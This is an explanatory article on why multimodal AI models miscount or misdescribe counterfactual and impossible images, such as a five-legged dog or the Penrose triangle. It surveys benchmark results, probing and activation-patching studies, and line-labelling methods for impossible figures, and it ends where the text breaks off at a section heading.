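# Contradictory and Impossible Images as a Source of Error in Multimodal Reasoning

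## Contradictory pictures and how a multimodal model answers questions about them

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images or video as input, so a user can ask it questions about a picture. Suppose the picture is a well-lit side view of a dog with five clearly visible legs, and the user asks, "How many legs does this animal have?" The right answer is five, but the model may well answer four, even if it correctly describes the dog's coat and the lawn behind it. If the user asks it to show its working, it may write out a count that stops at four.

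In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) put this question to models with pictures of this sort. Their work belongs to a growing body of research on pictures that conflict with common knowledge, with physics or with themselves, and on the wrong answers that result. Ordinary pictures hide the problem because anyone could guess that a normal dog has four legs without seeing it, so a correct answer is little evidence that the model used the picture. When the dog has five legs, that guess no longer matches the picture.

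### From image to answer

*From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists three parts that most multimodal models share: an encoder for each kind of input, a module that combines the inputs, and a large language model. For pictures, a vision encoder converts the image, patch by patch, into the numerical vectors that the language model reads. In Anthropic's Claude models, each patch of 28 by 28 pixels becomes one visual token, according to *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025). A token is the unit in which a language model processes text, usually a word or part of one, and a visual token is the equivalent for a piece of an image. A picture of 1000 by 750 pixels becomes 36 × 27 = 972 visual tokens, and a leg 50 pixels wide and 250 tall touches about twenty or thirty of them. Anthropic's system shrinks any picture over a size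 limit before the model receives it, which also makes small details smaller.

The system must then convert the encoder's vectors into a form that the language model can use. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how one family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba does this. A small network, the merger, compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into a single visual token of the size the language model uses internally. The system also adds features from three different depths of the encoder to the first three layers of the language model, to give it another source of fine visual detail. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that in the older Qwen 2.5 VL, the image's vectors sit in the language model's context like those of any other token. The model produces its answer one token at a time, drawing on the image and the text so far.

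The language model also has a learned prior, meaning expectations that come from regularities in its training data and exist before it processes a given image, such as that dogs have four legs. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) attributes such expectations to both the huge text corpora and the images used in training. Vo and colleagues point out that a language model can learn from text alone that chickens have two legs or that the American flag has fifty stars. Many multimodal models start as text-only language models to which developers later attach a vision encoder. Others train on text and images together, as Qwen3.5 does according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026), though it still has a vision encoder. Vo and colleagues think both kinds may inherit strong biases from text. The choice of training images may add to these biases. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's developers sampled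 well-known animals, landmarks and objects more heavily than rare ones, which plausibly makes the prior strongest for the same subjects that researchers like to alter.

A strong prior is not a defect in itself. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, where the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by how much better one hypothesis explains the evidence than the other. If one dog picture in 10,000 shows five legs, and a smudgy shape is 100 times likelier with five legs than with four, four is still ahead by about 100 to 1, and the shape is probably a tail or part of a second dog. If the picture is sharp and favours five by a million to one, five comes out ahead by about 100 to 1. Multimodal models are not programmed to do this calculation, and what happens inside them need not resemble it, but it gives a standard for judging their answers. By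 that standard, a clearly visible fifth leg should outweigh the prior. When the learned prior determines the answer even though the image shows otherwise, the error is a prior override.

Before the final answer, many models write a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that lead up to it. Zhu and colleagues give a formula for how likely a language model is to reach an answer $a$ from a text question $q$ by way of $n$ written steps. Multiplied out, it is

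$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{s_1,\dots,s_n} P(s_1 \mid q)\, P(s_2 \mid s_1, q) \cdots P(s_n \mid s_{n-1}, q)\, P(a \mid s_n)$$

where $s_1$ is the first step and $s_n$ the last. In words: take every chain the model might write, multiply the probability of that chain by the probability of the answer given its last step, and add up the results. This simplifies, since in practice a model draws on all the earlier steps, and on the image tokens too, when it writes the answer. The risk is visible in the formula all the same. Each step depends on the one before, so a wrong leg count early in the chain can carry through to the end.

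A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Seeing Is Believing?* that developers typically use reinforcement learning for this. The method makes high-scoring outputs more frequent by rewarding them. Qwen3-VL comes in thinking and non-thinking variants. Its training recipe starts with fine-tuning on long chains of thought, followed by imitation of stronger models and then reinforcement learning.

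The encoder usually processes the image only once, at the start. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) describes the image as fixed from then on, while the reasoning takes place entirely in text. The language model can use the visual tokens at every step, but they contain only the information that the encoder captured. Su, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning*, call this "thinking about images" and contrast it with "thinking with images", where cropping or zooming is a step in the reasoning.

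*Thinking Without Images* (2026) divides zooming in into two steps: deciding where to look and obtaining the local evidence. In the version by Yasser and Abrams, the model writes the pixel coordinates of a rectangle, and a program crops that area from the full-resolution original, enlarges it and returns it as a new image. The dog's legs cover many more patches in this new image. Doshi's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) explains that Google's model writes Python code to make the crop, which is added to the model's context before it answers. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) announced a similar ability for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models that the company has since withdrawn from ChatGPT.

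*Thinking Without Images* proposes that, instead of cropping the image, the model name a region and write down what a closer look would reveal. This avoids processing extra images. With a picture of a five-legged dog, however, the model's prior that dogs have four legs could shape the imagined close-up, because no new evidence from the picture constrains it.

### Four kinds of contradictory picture

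A picture can contradict a familiar fact, as the five-legged dog does. Researchers call a picture of a familiar subject with one telling feature changed a counterfactual image. The scene is improbable but not impossible, since animals are sometimes born with extra limbs and a photograph of such a dog could be genuine.

A picture of a piano hanging in mid-air with nothing holding it up shows a physically impossible scene, because it violates physical law. The description is still coherent, and one can imagine a world with other laws in which it is true, so the viewer notices the conflict only by applying knowledge of gravity. Some scenes are hard to classify as physically impossible because a still image leaves out what came before and after. *IllusionVQA* (Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024) mentions a picture from earlier work of a lit candle inside a sealed bottle, but a real candle would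 burn there for a while, until the oxygen ran low.

An impossible figure is a drawing in which each part looks like a solid object, but no solid object matches the whole. The best-known example is the Penrose triangle. Shahgir and colleagues show an elephant whose legs turn into background and whose background turns into legs. Counting the legs along the body and counting them along the ground can give different numbers, and neither count is more correct. The contradiction doesn't depend on knowledge of elephants, because one part of the drawing shows solid leg where another part shows empty space.

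The remaining kind is a conflict between a picture and the text that accompanies it, such as a caption reading "a dog on its four legs" under the five-legged dog. The picture may also be ordinary and the text wrong, as when a caption gives a normal dog five legs. A question can conflict with a picture too, though less openly. Vo and colleagues cite an earlier test that asks "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?" beside a picture in which the cat is the smaller animal.

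A contradiction is a set of claims that cannot all be true. Impossible figures are contradictory in this sense, and so are pictures that conflict with their captions. The five-legged dog and the floating piano conflict only with what the viewer already believes about the world, so "five" is a complete answer to the question about the dog. The question about the elephant has no correct number, and an answer about the wrongly captioned dog has to make clear whether it follows the picture or the caption.

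### Illusions and invisible noise

A visual illusion is a picture of a possible scene whose appearance misleads the viewer about what is there. One example in *IllusionVQA* is a grid in which some cells look pale yellow although every cell is white. The grid contains no contradiction, and only the viewer's first impression is wrong. Psychologists often use the word more broadly. Richard Gregory sorted illusions into ambiguities, distortions, paradoxes and fictions, and his scheme counts impossible figures as paradoxes, which is why they appear in tests of illusions. It is still useful to distinguish the two, because careful checking corrects the mistaken impression an illusion creates but confirms that an impossible figure is contradictory. Hou and colleagues make a related distinction in their own test, which classifies a hand with six fingers as an anomaly and puts illusions in separate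 categories.

An illusion can become a counterfactual image if it is altered. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because larger circles surround one and smaller circles surround the other. Because the figure is famous, a model can learn from its training data that the correct answer is "equal". Vo and colleagues drew versions in which the central circles differ in size. A model that recognises the figure and answers "equal" then makes the same mistake as one that says a dog has four legs when the image shows a different number.

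Computer scientists use the term adversarial examples for images altered by imperceptible noise. An attacker takes an ordinary picture and changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The attacker picks changes that push the model's output towards a wrong answer, often by calculating how the output responds to each pixel. People still see a dog with four legs, and the right answer is still four. Unlike the picture of the five-legged dog, where anyone can see the extra leg, the altered picture shows nothing that conflicts with common knowledge or with the rest of the scene.

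### Where the answer goes wrong

When a model answers "four" to a question about how many legs the five-legged dog has, it may have misperceived the image, given too little weight to the visual evidence relative to its prior that dogs have four legs, or made an error in inference.

The error is a failure of perception if the encoder's vectors do not represent the fifth leg as separate from the others. The leg may be thin, overlap another, or have lost its outline when the system shrank the picture. The evidence then never reaches the language model, and more reasoning over the same vectors will not recover it, though a magnified crop might.

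A failure of weighing, or prior override, occurs later, when the vectors carry evidence of a fifth leg but the expectation of four has more influence on the output. The resulting answers look much like those of a model that can't count. Alzahrani and colleagues try to separate the two problems by asking mostly about small numbers of ears, wheels or legs, where poor counting is least likely to cause errors. If a model can count to five in other pictures but answers here with the usual number for the animal, the prior is the most likely cause.

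A model can also describe a picture correctly but draw the wrong inference. For example, it might write that the dog has two legs in front and three behind, then conclude that it has four legs.

An inference is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, whether or not the premises are in fact true. Suppose a picture shows a dog with two front legs and three hind legs. "This dog has two front legs and two hind legs, so it has four legs" is a valid inference from a false premise. The mistake happened before the reasoning began, in seeing the picture or in weighing the visual evidence. "Two in front and three behind, so four" is an invalid inference from true premises. Both lead to the same wrong number, but only the invalid inference is a failure of reasoning in the narrow sense. OpenAI lists perception errors among the limitations of o3 and o4-mini, noting that a misperception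 can make the final answer wrong even when the reasoning steps are correct.

Some chains of reasoning are harder to classify, such as "dogs have four legs, this is a dog, so this animal has four legs" (Vo and colleagues give a version with a chicken as an example of a shortcut). If the first premise means that every dog has four legs, the inference is valid but the premise is false. If it means that dogs normally have four legs, the premise is true but the conclusion doesn't follow, though it is a good guess for someone who hasn't seen the dog. On either reading, the argument is a prior override written out as reasoning.

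Valid reasoning offers even less protection against error when the premises strictly contradict each other. In classical logic, any conclusion follows validly from such premises, including two conclusions that exclude each other. In its chain of thought about the impossible elephant, a model could validly infer one number of legs from the upper half of the drawing and another from the lower half.

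A model's chain of thought often doesn't show where an error occurred. Given a picture of a five-legged animal, a model may write "I count four legs" because its encoder missed the fifth leg, or because its prior expectation of four legs overrode what the encoder detected. To tell which happened, a researcher needs evidence from outside the chain, such as a measurement of whether the model's internal vectors encode the fifth leg.

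## When a picture contradicts what the model has learned

A made-up example shows how a learned prior can defeat good evidence. Suppose a model starts out treating four legs as 1,000 times likelier than five for any dog, and a particular picture favours five legs by 100 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives

$$\frac{P(\text{four}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{five}\mid\text{image})} = \frac{1000}{1}\times\frac{1}{100} = \frac{10}{1}$$

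so four is still ahead by 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. For a dim or cluttered picture that is a reasonable answer. It becomes a prior override if the picture is clear enough to favour five by a million to one and the model answers as though the figure were 100. The same wrong answer would come from a model that used the evidence in full but began with an absurd prior of a billion to one. The output is "four" in both cases, so researchers have to change the picture, the question or the network itself to learn more.

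Systematic tests with such pictures go back to 2023, when Bitton-Guetta and colleagues released the WHOOPS! collection. *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes it as images that designers made with public image generators, such as Midjourney, to violate common sense. Several tests followed, but many named the oddity in the question ("Does the car have square wheels?"), so it was unclear whether the picture or the wording had misled the model. They also became fairly easy for models. Vo and colleagues list two on which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 81.2% and 89.4%.

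### The VLMBias test

Vo and colleagues designed their own test, VLMBias, around neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", which don't mention dogs or the number four. They had o4-mini list 100 well-known species, then had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side and add a leg. They kept 91 pictures in which the extra leg was clearly visible, 23 of birds with three legs and 68 of mammals with five. Other pictures show cars and sports shoes with altered badges, and the researchers drew the rest with code. The set includes every picture at three sizes, for a total of 1,392 images.

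The main experiments used five models from the first half of 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 66 unmodified pictures, all five named the subject and gave the right count every time. On the counterfactual pictures, their mean accuracy was 17.05%. On average, 75.70% of their answers matched the wrong answer that common knowledge would suggest (the mean bias rate). The three reasoning models did only slightly better than the other two.

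| Subject area | Change to the picture | Correct (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Logos | Extra or altered stripes, rings or points | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 | 88.92 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | Famous figure altered so that the answer reverses | 50.87 | 49.05 |
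| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Mean | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The overall mean somewhat overstates the models' performance. The illusion questions are yes-or-no, so guessing earns 50%, and half of the illusion pictures are unmodified originals. Scores in the other six areas average about 11.4%.

The illusion score also combines two opposite results, since the models were right on 78.02% of the original figures but only 23.74% of the modified ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 92.17% to 5.05%, about what one would expect from a model that recognises the Ebbinghaus figure and gives the textbook answer. Sonnet 3.7 was the exception, scoring 42.68% on the originals and 65.91% on the modified versions. A high score on famous illusions is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared any lengths or sizes.

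Rephrasing the question made little difference. The models were right for only 25.11% of the counterfactual pictures when asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" or the equivalent question in the other areas. Vo and colleagues also showed the normal and altered animals side by side and asked whether they had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always no, but the models gave it only 11.76% of the time. Printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture cut mean accuracy by 4.49 points. This fits the idea that part of the prior comes from text, because the name gives no information about the stripes in the picture.

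The researchers also tested 78 people on the animal pictures, varying how long each picture stayed on the screen. At 0.2 seconds, people counted the legs of the altered animals correctly 50.00% of the time, and at two seconds, 93.75%. (The paper's main text gives the range as roughly 45% to 96%, which does not quite match its detailed table.) The percentages are imprecise because each group had only 16 to 28 people, who each saw five altered animals, but even the group given 0.2 seconds did far better than the models' 2.12%.

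Vo and colleagues compared a small and a large model from each of two families whose weights anyone can download. In both families, the larger model's errors were more often the expected ones. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised the bias rate from 52.56% to 67.94% and lowered accuracy from 16.62% to 13.87%. In Mistral's Pixtral, going from 12 to 124 billion raised the bias rate from 58.96% to 72.31%, while accuracy rose slightly from 12.15% to 13.60%. Vo and colleagues suggest that models with more knowledge are more biased, but four models can't establish that.

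### Results from later models

Vo and colleagues published the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 and added two models from the second half of 2025. xAI's Grok-4 scored 17.71%, no better than the older models, though its bias rate was lower at 54.32%. GPT-5 scored 30.72%, with a bias rate of 57.36%. Most of its gain came from chess pieces, where it got 84.72% right, compared with 4.76% on animals.

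*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a different set of pictures. In its counting task, GPT-5 was right 26.7% of the time when shown the original and counterfactual images together. Another 72.7% of its answers were classed as PFER, which appears to mean errors that follow the prior, and only 0.7% were wrong in some other way. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B scored 35.9% with both images, against about 13% with the counterfactual image alone, so a normal picture for comparison can help. But the same pairing lowered its accuracy by 16.9 points on a task about whether an object is present. Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject, with GPT-5 scoring 86.3% on industrial pictures and 39.9% on medical ones.

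These results suggest that the effect was not limited to early 2025. They do not show how often it occurs in the strongest models of late 2026, and the jump on chess pieces suggests that the old figures may no longer hold everywhere.

### Whether the models simply cannot count

The high bias rate in VLMBias is some evidence that its results reflect more than the poor counting multimodal models had already shown. A model that only counts badly should spread its errors on a five-legged dog over three, six and seven, but the models gave the animal's usual number of legs 94.14% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues use the same logic when they sort wrong counts into "biased" and "other error". However, a model that cannot make out the legs at all may guess the usual number, and it would then have a high bias rate too.

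Better evidence comes from counting tasks where the model has no strong expectation of the answer. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) tested the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Both scored 0% on the VLMBias animals but near the maximum on an "unbiased" counting version of the animal task, so they could evidently already count small numbers. Training them on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals raised their scores on the VLMBias animals to between about 22% and 35%, but helped little with other objects.

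Vo and colleagues removed cues that identify the subject by cutting the subjects of photographs out of their backgrounds and redrawing the abstract pictures without their usual setting. Mean accuracy rose by 21.09 points to 38.14%, and the bias rate fell by 40.58 points to 35.12%. Answers that were neither right nor the expected number grew from about 7% of the total to about 27%, so the models often miscounted even when they didn't give the expected number. The objection is therefore partly right. The prior was hiding a weakness in counting, and removing the background may also have made the relevant parts easier to see.

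The most direct test is a linear probe, which checks whether a network's internal vectors contain a given piece of information. The researchers freeze the network, collect its vectors for many labelled pictures and train a simple classifier on them. The classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs "five" if the total passes a threshold. It cannot analyse pictures itself, so if it can separate five-legged from four-legged animals in pictures it was not trained on, the vectors must already contain information that distinguishes the two.

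Vo and colleagues probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, for the number of legs in pictures of mammals, using 5,598 pictures for training and 696 for the test. The probe predicted the leg count from the vision encoder's output with 95.26% accuracy. Its accuracy was 91.24% after the step that converts the vectors for the language model and 89.08% at the language model's last layer. The complete model scored 49.71%, about the same as a coin toss, because it answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals.

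This suggests that the failure is one of weighing or inference, in the earlier division, rather than perception. The evidence enters the language model and is still there at the last layer, but it doesn't determine the answer. This evidence is limited, though, because LLaVA-OneVision-S is not one of the five main models and its language model has only half a billion parameters. The probe was also trained on thousands of labelled examples, and if only the five-legged pictures went through the image editor, it may have detected traces of the editing as well as legs. The same model scored just 65.52% at telling four plain rectangles from five, while the probe reached 99.42%. There is no usual number of rectangles for the model to have learned, so part of its difficulty is turning what it has encoded into a number, whether or not the picture contradicts a prior.

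Larger models show hints of the same gap. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was shown an Audi badge with a fifth ring, its last layer gave high attention to all five rings, but it answered "4". Attention maps alone are weak evidence, since a high weight on a region doesn't establish what the model extracts from it. Moondream-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that marks the position of each thing it counts, got 74.36% of the VLMBias animals right, so the pictures do contain the information a model needs to count correctly.

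### Whether it is rational to trust the prior

Another defence of the models is that the prior does decide the answer, and should. If the odds favour "four" by 10 to 1, a model that always answers "four" will be right ten times out of eleven. The same model will fail nearly every question in a test made up only of altered animals, and that failure reflects the choice of pictures as much as the model. The argument is fair in that a score of 2.12% on such a test does not show how often a model would be wrong in everyday use.

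The appeal to prior knowledge is a weaker defence of the models' answers, because a sensible observer relies less on prior knowledge as the evidence improves. The people in the study did this. After 0.2 seconds, 34.44% of their answers matched the usual number of legs, but after two seconds only 5.00% did. Models have no such time limit, and larger images barely helped them. Tripling the images' longer side from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised mean accuracy over the whole test from 15.43% to 18.28%.

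Vo and colleagues found that instructions helped only slightly. Telling the models to rely on the picture alone, and not on what they already knew, raised accuracy by 1.87 points. Asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70 points. When asked how confident they were, o4-mini and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 91.25%, although fewer than one in five of their answers were correct.

The most informative experiment changed the prior itself. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 and o4-mini a labelled four-legged animal and a labelled five-legged one, then added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52% to 60.81%. This suggests that the model had the visual evidence but its prior had outweighed it, though a model could also score well by copying the "five" from the example, since about three-quarters of the test animals have five legs. o4-mini's bias rate, the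 share of answers giving the usual leg count, fell from 97.25% to 13.04%, but its accuracy reached only 8.30%. Nearly four-fifths of its answers were now wrong in some other way, so an overly strong prior cannot fully explain o4-mini's errors.

The patterned grids raise a further problem for the defence. Vo and colleagues invented these patterns, so no training data could have taught a model what the odd cell should contain, yet 56.02% of the wrong answers matched what the surrounding cells implied. Apparently, a regular pattern within a single picture can influence a model's answer much as knowledge of the world does.

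### Beyond counting: the ContraSense test

VLMBias consists mostly of counting tasks with small changes. Lin and colleagues built ContraSense to cover whole scenes that defy expectation. GPT-4.1 wrote captions and questions for strange scenes, each with at least two kinds of object, and an image generator then drew the scenes. Five human checkers removed mismatched pictures and questions that revealed their own answers, such as one asking for the colour of "the green tiger". The 18,000 candidate image-caption pairs yielded 4,698 question-and-answer samples.

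A scene can belong to more than one of five categories, one of which is physical impossibility. The table gives the accuracy of three of the eight models by category.

| Category | Example | GPT-4.1 (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | LLaVA-NeXT-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | A wooden boat in a bathroom | 62.30 | 57.51 | 42.49 |
| Wrong attribute | A black banana | 58.90 | 52.13 | 38.10 |
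| Wrong size | A cat towering over a city | 62.17 | 50.56 | 34.83 |
| Physically impossible | A full glass of water floating in mid-air | 61.56 | 54.72 | 35.61 |
| Wrong function or state | A burning ice cube | 45.45 | 50.00 | 32.73 |
| Ordinary scenes | (comparison set) | 86.08 | 91.95 | 79.18 |

There are six types of multiple-choice question, each with five options. They ask what an object is, its colour, how many there are, whether it is counterintuitive, how two objects relate, and which description captures the anomaly. The score is strict. If $p_{ij}$ is how correct the model is on question type $j$ for sample $i$, then

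$$\text{Contra-Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{1\le j\le 6} p_{ij}$$

so each sample counts only as much as the model's worst answer on it. A model that got every type right 92% of the time, with its errors falling independently, would end up at about 60%.

That is close to the best overall result, GPT-4.1's 60.03%. The other models scored between 35.89% and 54.02%, while people scored 96.04%. All eight models scored 26 to 45 points higher on a matching set of ordinary scenes. The models are old for a 2026 paper, and the newest from OpenAI is GPT-4.1, so the results reflect an earlier generation.

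Physically impossible scenes were not especially hard here. GPT-4.1 did about as well on them as on objects in the wrong place, and the other three closed models came within five points. That makes sense, since most of the questions are about what is in the picture, and "a glass" is still the right answer when the glass is floating. Lin and colleagues say that wrong functions and states were hardest for every model, but their figures show this for only six of the eight. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/110, which suggests that it contains only about 110 samples, so small differences there mean little.

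Lin and colleagues separately analysed a set of questions whose answers directly contradict common expectation. GPT-4.1 chose the right description of the anomaly 71.60% of the time, but gave the right colour only 35.00% of the time and correctly judged whether an object was counterintuitive in 30.90% of cases. Even on choosing the description, the four open models scored between 20% and 33%, where guessing gives 20%. Choosing the right caption for a strange scene is evidently a different skill from answering a plain question about it.

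The researchers also measured a blind baseline by replacing the images with noise. The models still averaged more than 95% on the common-sense questions about ordinary scenes, but did far worse on the anomaly questions in ContraSense. This confirms that models need the image to answer the anomaly questions. It also complicates the comparison between the two sets, since some of the gap arises because models can answer the ordinary questions without using the image. Contra-Acc records whether an answer is right or wrong, but not whether a wrong answer is the one common sense would suggest, so unlike a bias rate, it cannot separate prior override from other errors.

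### Where sight and prior compete inside the network

A probe detects information in a network but can't establish that the network uses it. To find which parts of a model settle a conflict, researchers alter its internal activity and see how the answer changes. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues did this in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) with five open models of 3 to 10 billion parameters, from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families. Their pictures show 469 everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They asked two questions about each picture. For the strawberry, these were "What color is this strawberry here?", where the right answer is blue, and "What color is a strawberry usually?", where it is red.

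The models scored at least 86% when asked what colour was in the picture. When shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are, they scored between 17.7% and 55.7%, because they often answered blue. This is the reverse of the VLMBias result, since the picture overrode what the models had learned.

To trace the mechanism, Lietzow and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on one picture with each question in turn and recorded the output of each attention head, a small component that moves information between tokens. Then they pasted a single head's output from one run into the other, at the point where the model produces its answer. A restoration score measures how far the answer moves:

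$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's internal score for "red" minus its score for "blue", the source is the run that supplies the head's output, and the target is the run that receives it. For illustration, suppose the "usually" run has $\Delta = 4$ and the "here" run has $\Delta = -6$. If pasting one head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run lowers $\Delta$ to $-1$, then $R = (-1-4)/(-6-4) = 0.5$, which means that head alone moves $\Delta$ halfway from its "usually" value to its "here" value.

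Most heads had almost no effect, but between 2.5% and 4.8% stood out, mainly in the second half of the network. Lietzow and colleagues call the larger group of these "promoting heads", and each model had between 8 and 24 of them. Setting their output to zero switched 68% to 96% of the "usually" answers from the known colour to the visible one, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the "here" answers. The researchers conclude that these models give visual answers by default, while answers from stored knowledge depend on a few late components that promote them. Some of the promoting heads seem to redirect the flow of information, and a few later ones write the answer itself.

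The finding also holds beyond colour. Lietzow and colleagues repeated the procedure on WHOOPS! pictures, such as a snowman in a desert and a cube-shaped watermelon, and recovered most of the same heads, including 19 of 21 in Qwen-VL 7B. Zeroing the promoting heads found with these pictures flipped 38.1% to 59.3% of knowledge-based answers and 3.7% to 14.3% of visual ones. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models, with only 17 to 33 usable pictures per model.

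*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied the conflict by strengthening or weakening attention heads. It ranked the heads in LLaVA-NeXT and Google's Gemma 3 by how strongly they pushed the output towards the answer the model had learned or the one visible in the image. Strengthening the heads that favour stored knowledge made both models rely on it more. Of the 20 heads that most favoured the visible answer on a WHOOPS!-based set, 13 in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 in Gemma 3 were also in the top 20 for the recoloured objects. The overlap was lower for heads that favour stored knowledge, at 10 of 20.

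The idea that models rely on vision by default is hard to reconcile with models answering "four" for 94% of altered animals, but the visual evidence in the two tasks is very different. Blue covers the whole strawberry, whereas a fifth leg takes up a small part of the picture and matters only once the model has counted the legs. The colour may be such strong evidence for the visible answer that no ordinary prior can outweigh it. Lietzow and colleagues also analysed only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, which excludes cases in which a model asked about the picture answered from memory.

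Lietzow and colleagues' main contrast also changes the question while keeping the picture fixed, so the heads may partly be responding to the word "usually". When they changed the picture and kept the question fixed, zeroing the promoting heads flipped up to 40.6% of visual answers, which suggests that these answers are less robust than the main result implies. The heads that produce "red" when the question asks for an object's usual colour may plausibly also produce "four" when the model is asked to count the legs of a five-legged dog. Testing this would mean switching those heads off during the counting task, but their experiments cover only colours and WHOOPS! scenes.

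## When no solid object or single scene fits the picture

A five-legged dog could exist, and a model that counts its legs carefully gets the right answer. The Penrose triangle is harder because a model can describe every part correctly and still miss what is wrong. The drawing shows three straight, square beams joined end to end in a closed triangle. Each corner alone looks like two beams meeting at a right angle. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger, a mathematician, published the figure in 1958.

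im-possible.info's *The Eye Beguiled* gives two quick arguments that no such object exists. Three straight beams in a closed triangle must lie flat, so their angles add up to 180 degrees, but three right angles add up to 270. Alternatively, follow the beams. One lies horizontally, and of the two attached to its ends, one comes towards the viewer while the other goes away. The longer those two run, the farther apart they get, yet the drawing shows them meeting at the top.

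The contradiction in the impossible triangle lies in how its parts fit together, so a crop around one corner shows only a possible corner and removes the problem. This differs from a picture of a dog with an extra leg, where cropping around the leg makes it easier to see. To find the triangle's contradiction, a viewer has to work out how the beams run in depth and compare the results all the way around.

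### Line labelling

In 1971 David Huffman and Max Clowes independently published a way for a computer to check drawings of solids with flat faces. Kulpa (1983) describes this work as part of early research on robot vision. The method gives each line in the drawing one of four labels. A plus sign marks a convex edge with both faces in view, like the near edge of a box. A minus sign marks a concave edge with both faces in view, like the line where two walls of a room meet. An arrow marks an edge where the solid hides whatever is behind it, so only one of the edge's two faces is in view. The arrow can point either way along the line, which accounts for the other two labels, and by convention the visible face is on its right.

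The rules concern the junctions where lines meet. Sugihara's *Mathematics of Impossible Objects* lists the assumptions behind them: exactly three faces meet at each corner, the viewpoint does not make unrelated edges line up by coincidence, and the drawing shows the whole object but only its visible edges. Under those assumptions, most combinations of labels at a junction cannot occur.

| Junction | Description | Conceivable combinations | Combinations that can occur |
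|---|---|---|---|
| L | Two lines meet | 16 | 6 |
| Fork | Three lines meet, with every angle below 180° | 64 | 5 |
| Arrow | Three lines meet, with one angle above 180° | 64 | 3 |
| T | One line ends against a straight one | 64 | 4 |

At an arrow junction, for example, if the shaft is convex, the two barbs must either both be concave or both be edges where the solid hides the background, as at the outer corners of a cube. If the shaft is concave, both barbs must be convex. Each line must also keep the same label along its whole length. The computer searches for a set of labels that follows these rules at every junction, and if there is none, no solid of the assumed kind matches the drawing.

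In Shepard's elephant, the legs turn into background. The drawing has curved outlines, so the junction rules don't strictly apply to it, but it fails for the same reason. A hiding edge has solid on one side and background on the other. In the elephant, a line that has leg on its left near the body, for example, has leg on its right near the ground, so no single label fits the whole line.

The Penrose triangle, however, has a consistent labelling. It marks the outer outline and the edges of the central hole as hiding edges, and the three long lines along the middle of the beams as convex. These labels are legal at all twelve junctions in the usual drawing (three arrows, three Ts and six Ls). The labels record how each edge bends but not how far away it is, so a contradiction about distance goes undetected. A consistent labelling is therefore necessary, but not sufficient, for a drawing to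 show a real solid of this kind.

Huffman devised a less obvious example, which Futility Closet's *Huffman's Pyramid* (2015) reproduces. It looks like an ordinary three-sided pyramid with the top cut off. The three sloping sides lie in three planes, which meet at one point. Each sloping edge lies in two of those planes, so all three edges must meet at that point if extended. In Huffman's drawing, the extended edges don't meet at one point. Most people don't notice, possibly because a pyramid with a fourth edge hidden at the back would fit the drawing. Whether the drawing shows an impossible object therefore depends on what kind of object the viewer assumes, which Kulpa credits Huffman with recognising too.

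There is an exact test for flat-faced solids, which Sugihara states as a theorem. The drawing gives the horizontal and vertical position $(x, y)$ of each corner but not its depth $z$. If a corner lies on a face, then

$$z = ax + by + c$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are unknown numbers that describe how the face tilts and how far away it is. Every corner on every face contributes one such equation. Further conditions state which parts are in front of which. Writing all the unknowns as one list $w$, the equations become $Aw = 0$ and the conditions $Bw > 0$, and the drawing shows a possible solid exactly when some $w$ satisfies both. Sugihara calls the theorem too strict for practical use. A cut-off pyramid sketched by hand would fail if one edge were half a millimetre out, although anyone can see what it is meant to show.

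### Penrose's loop test

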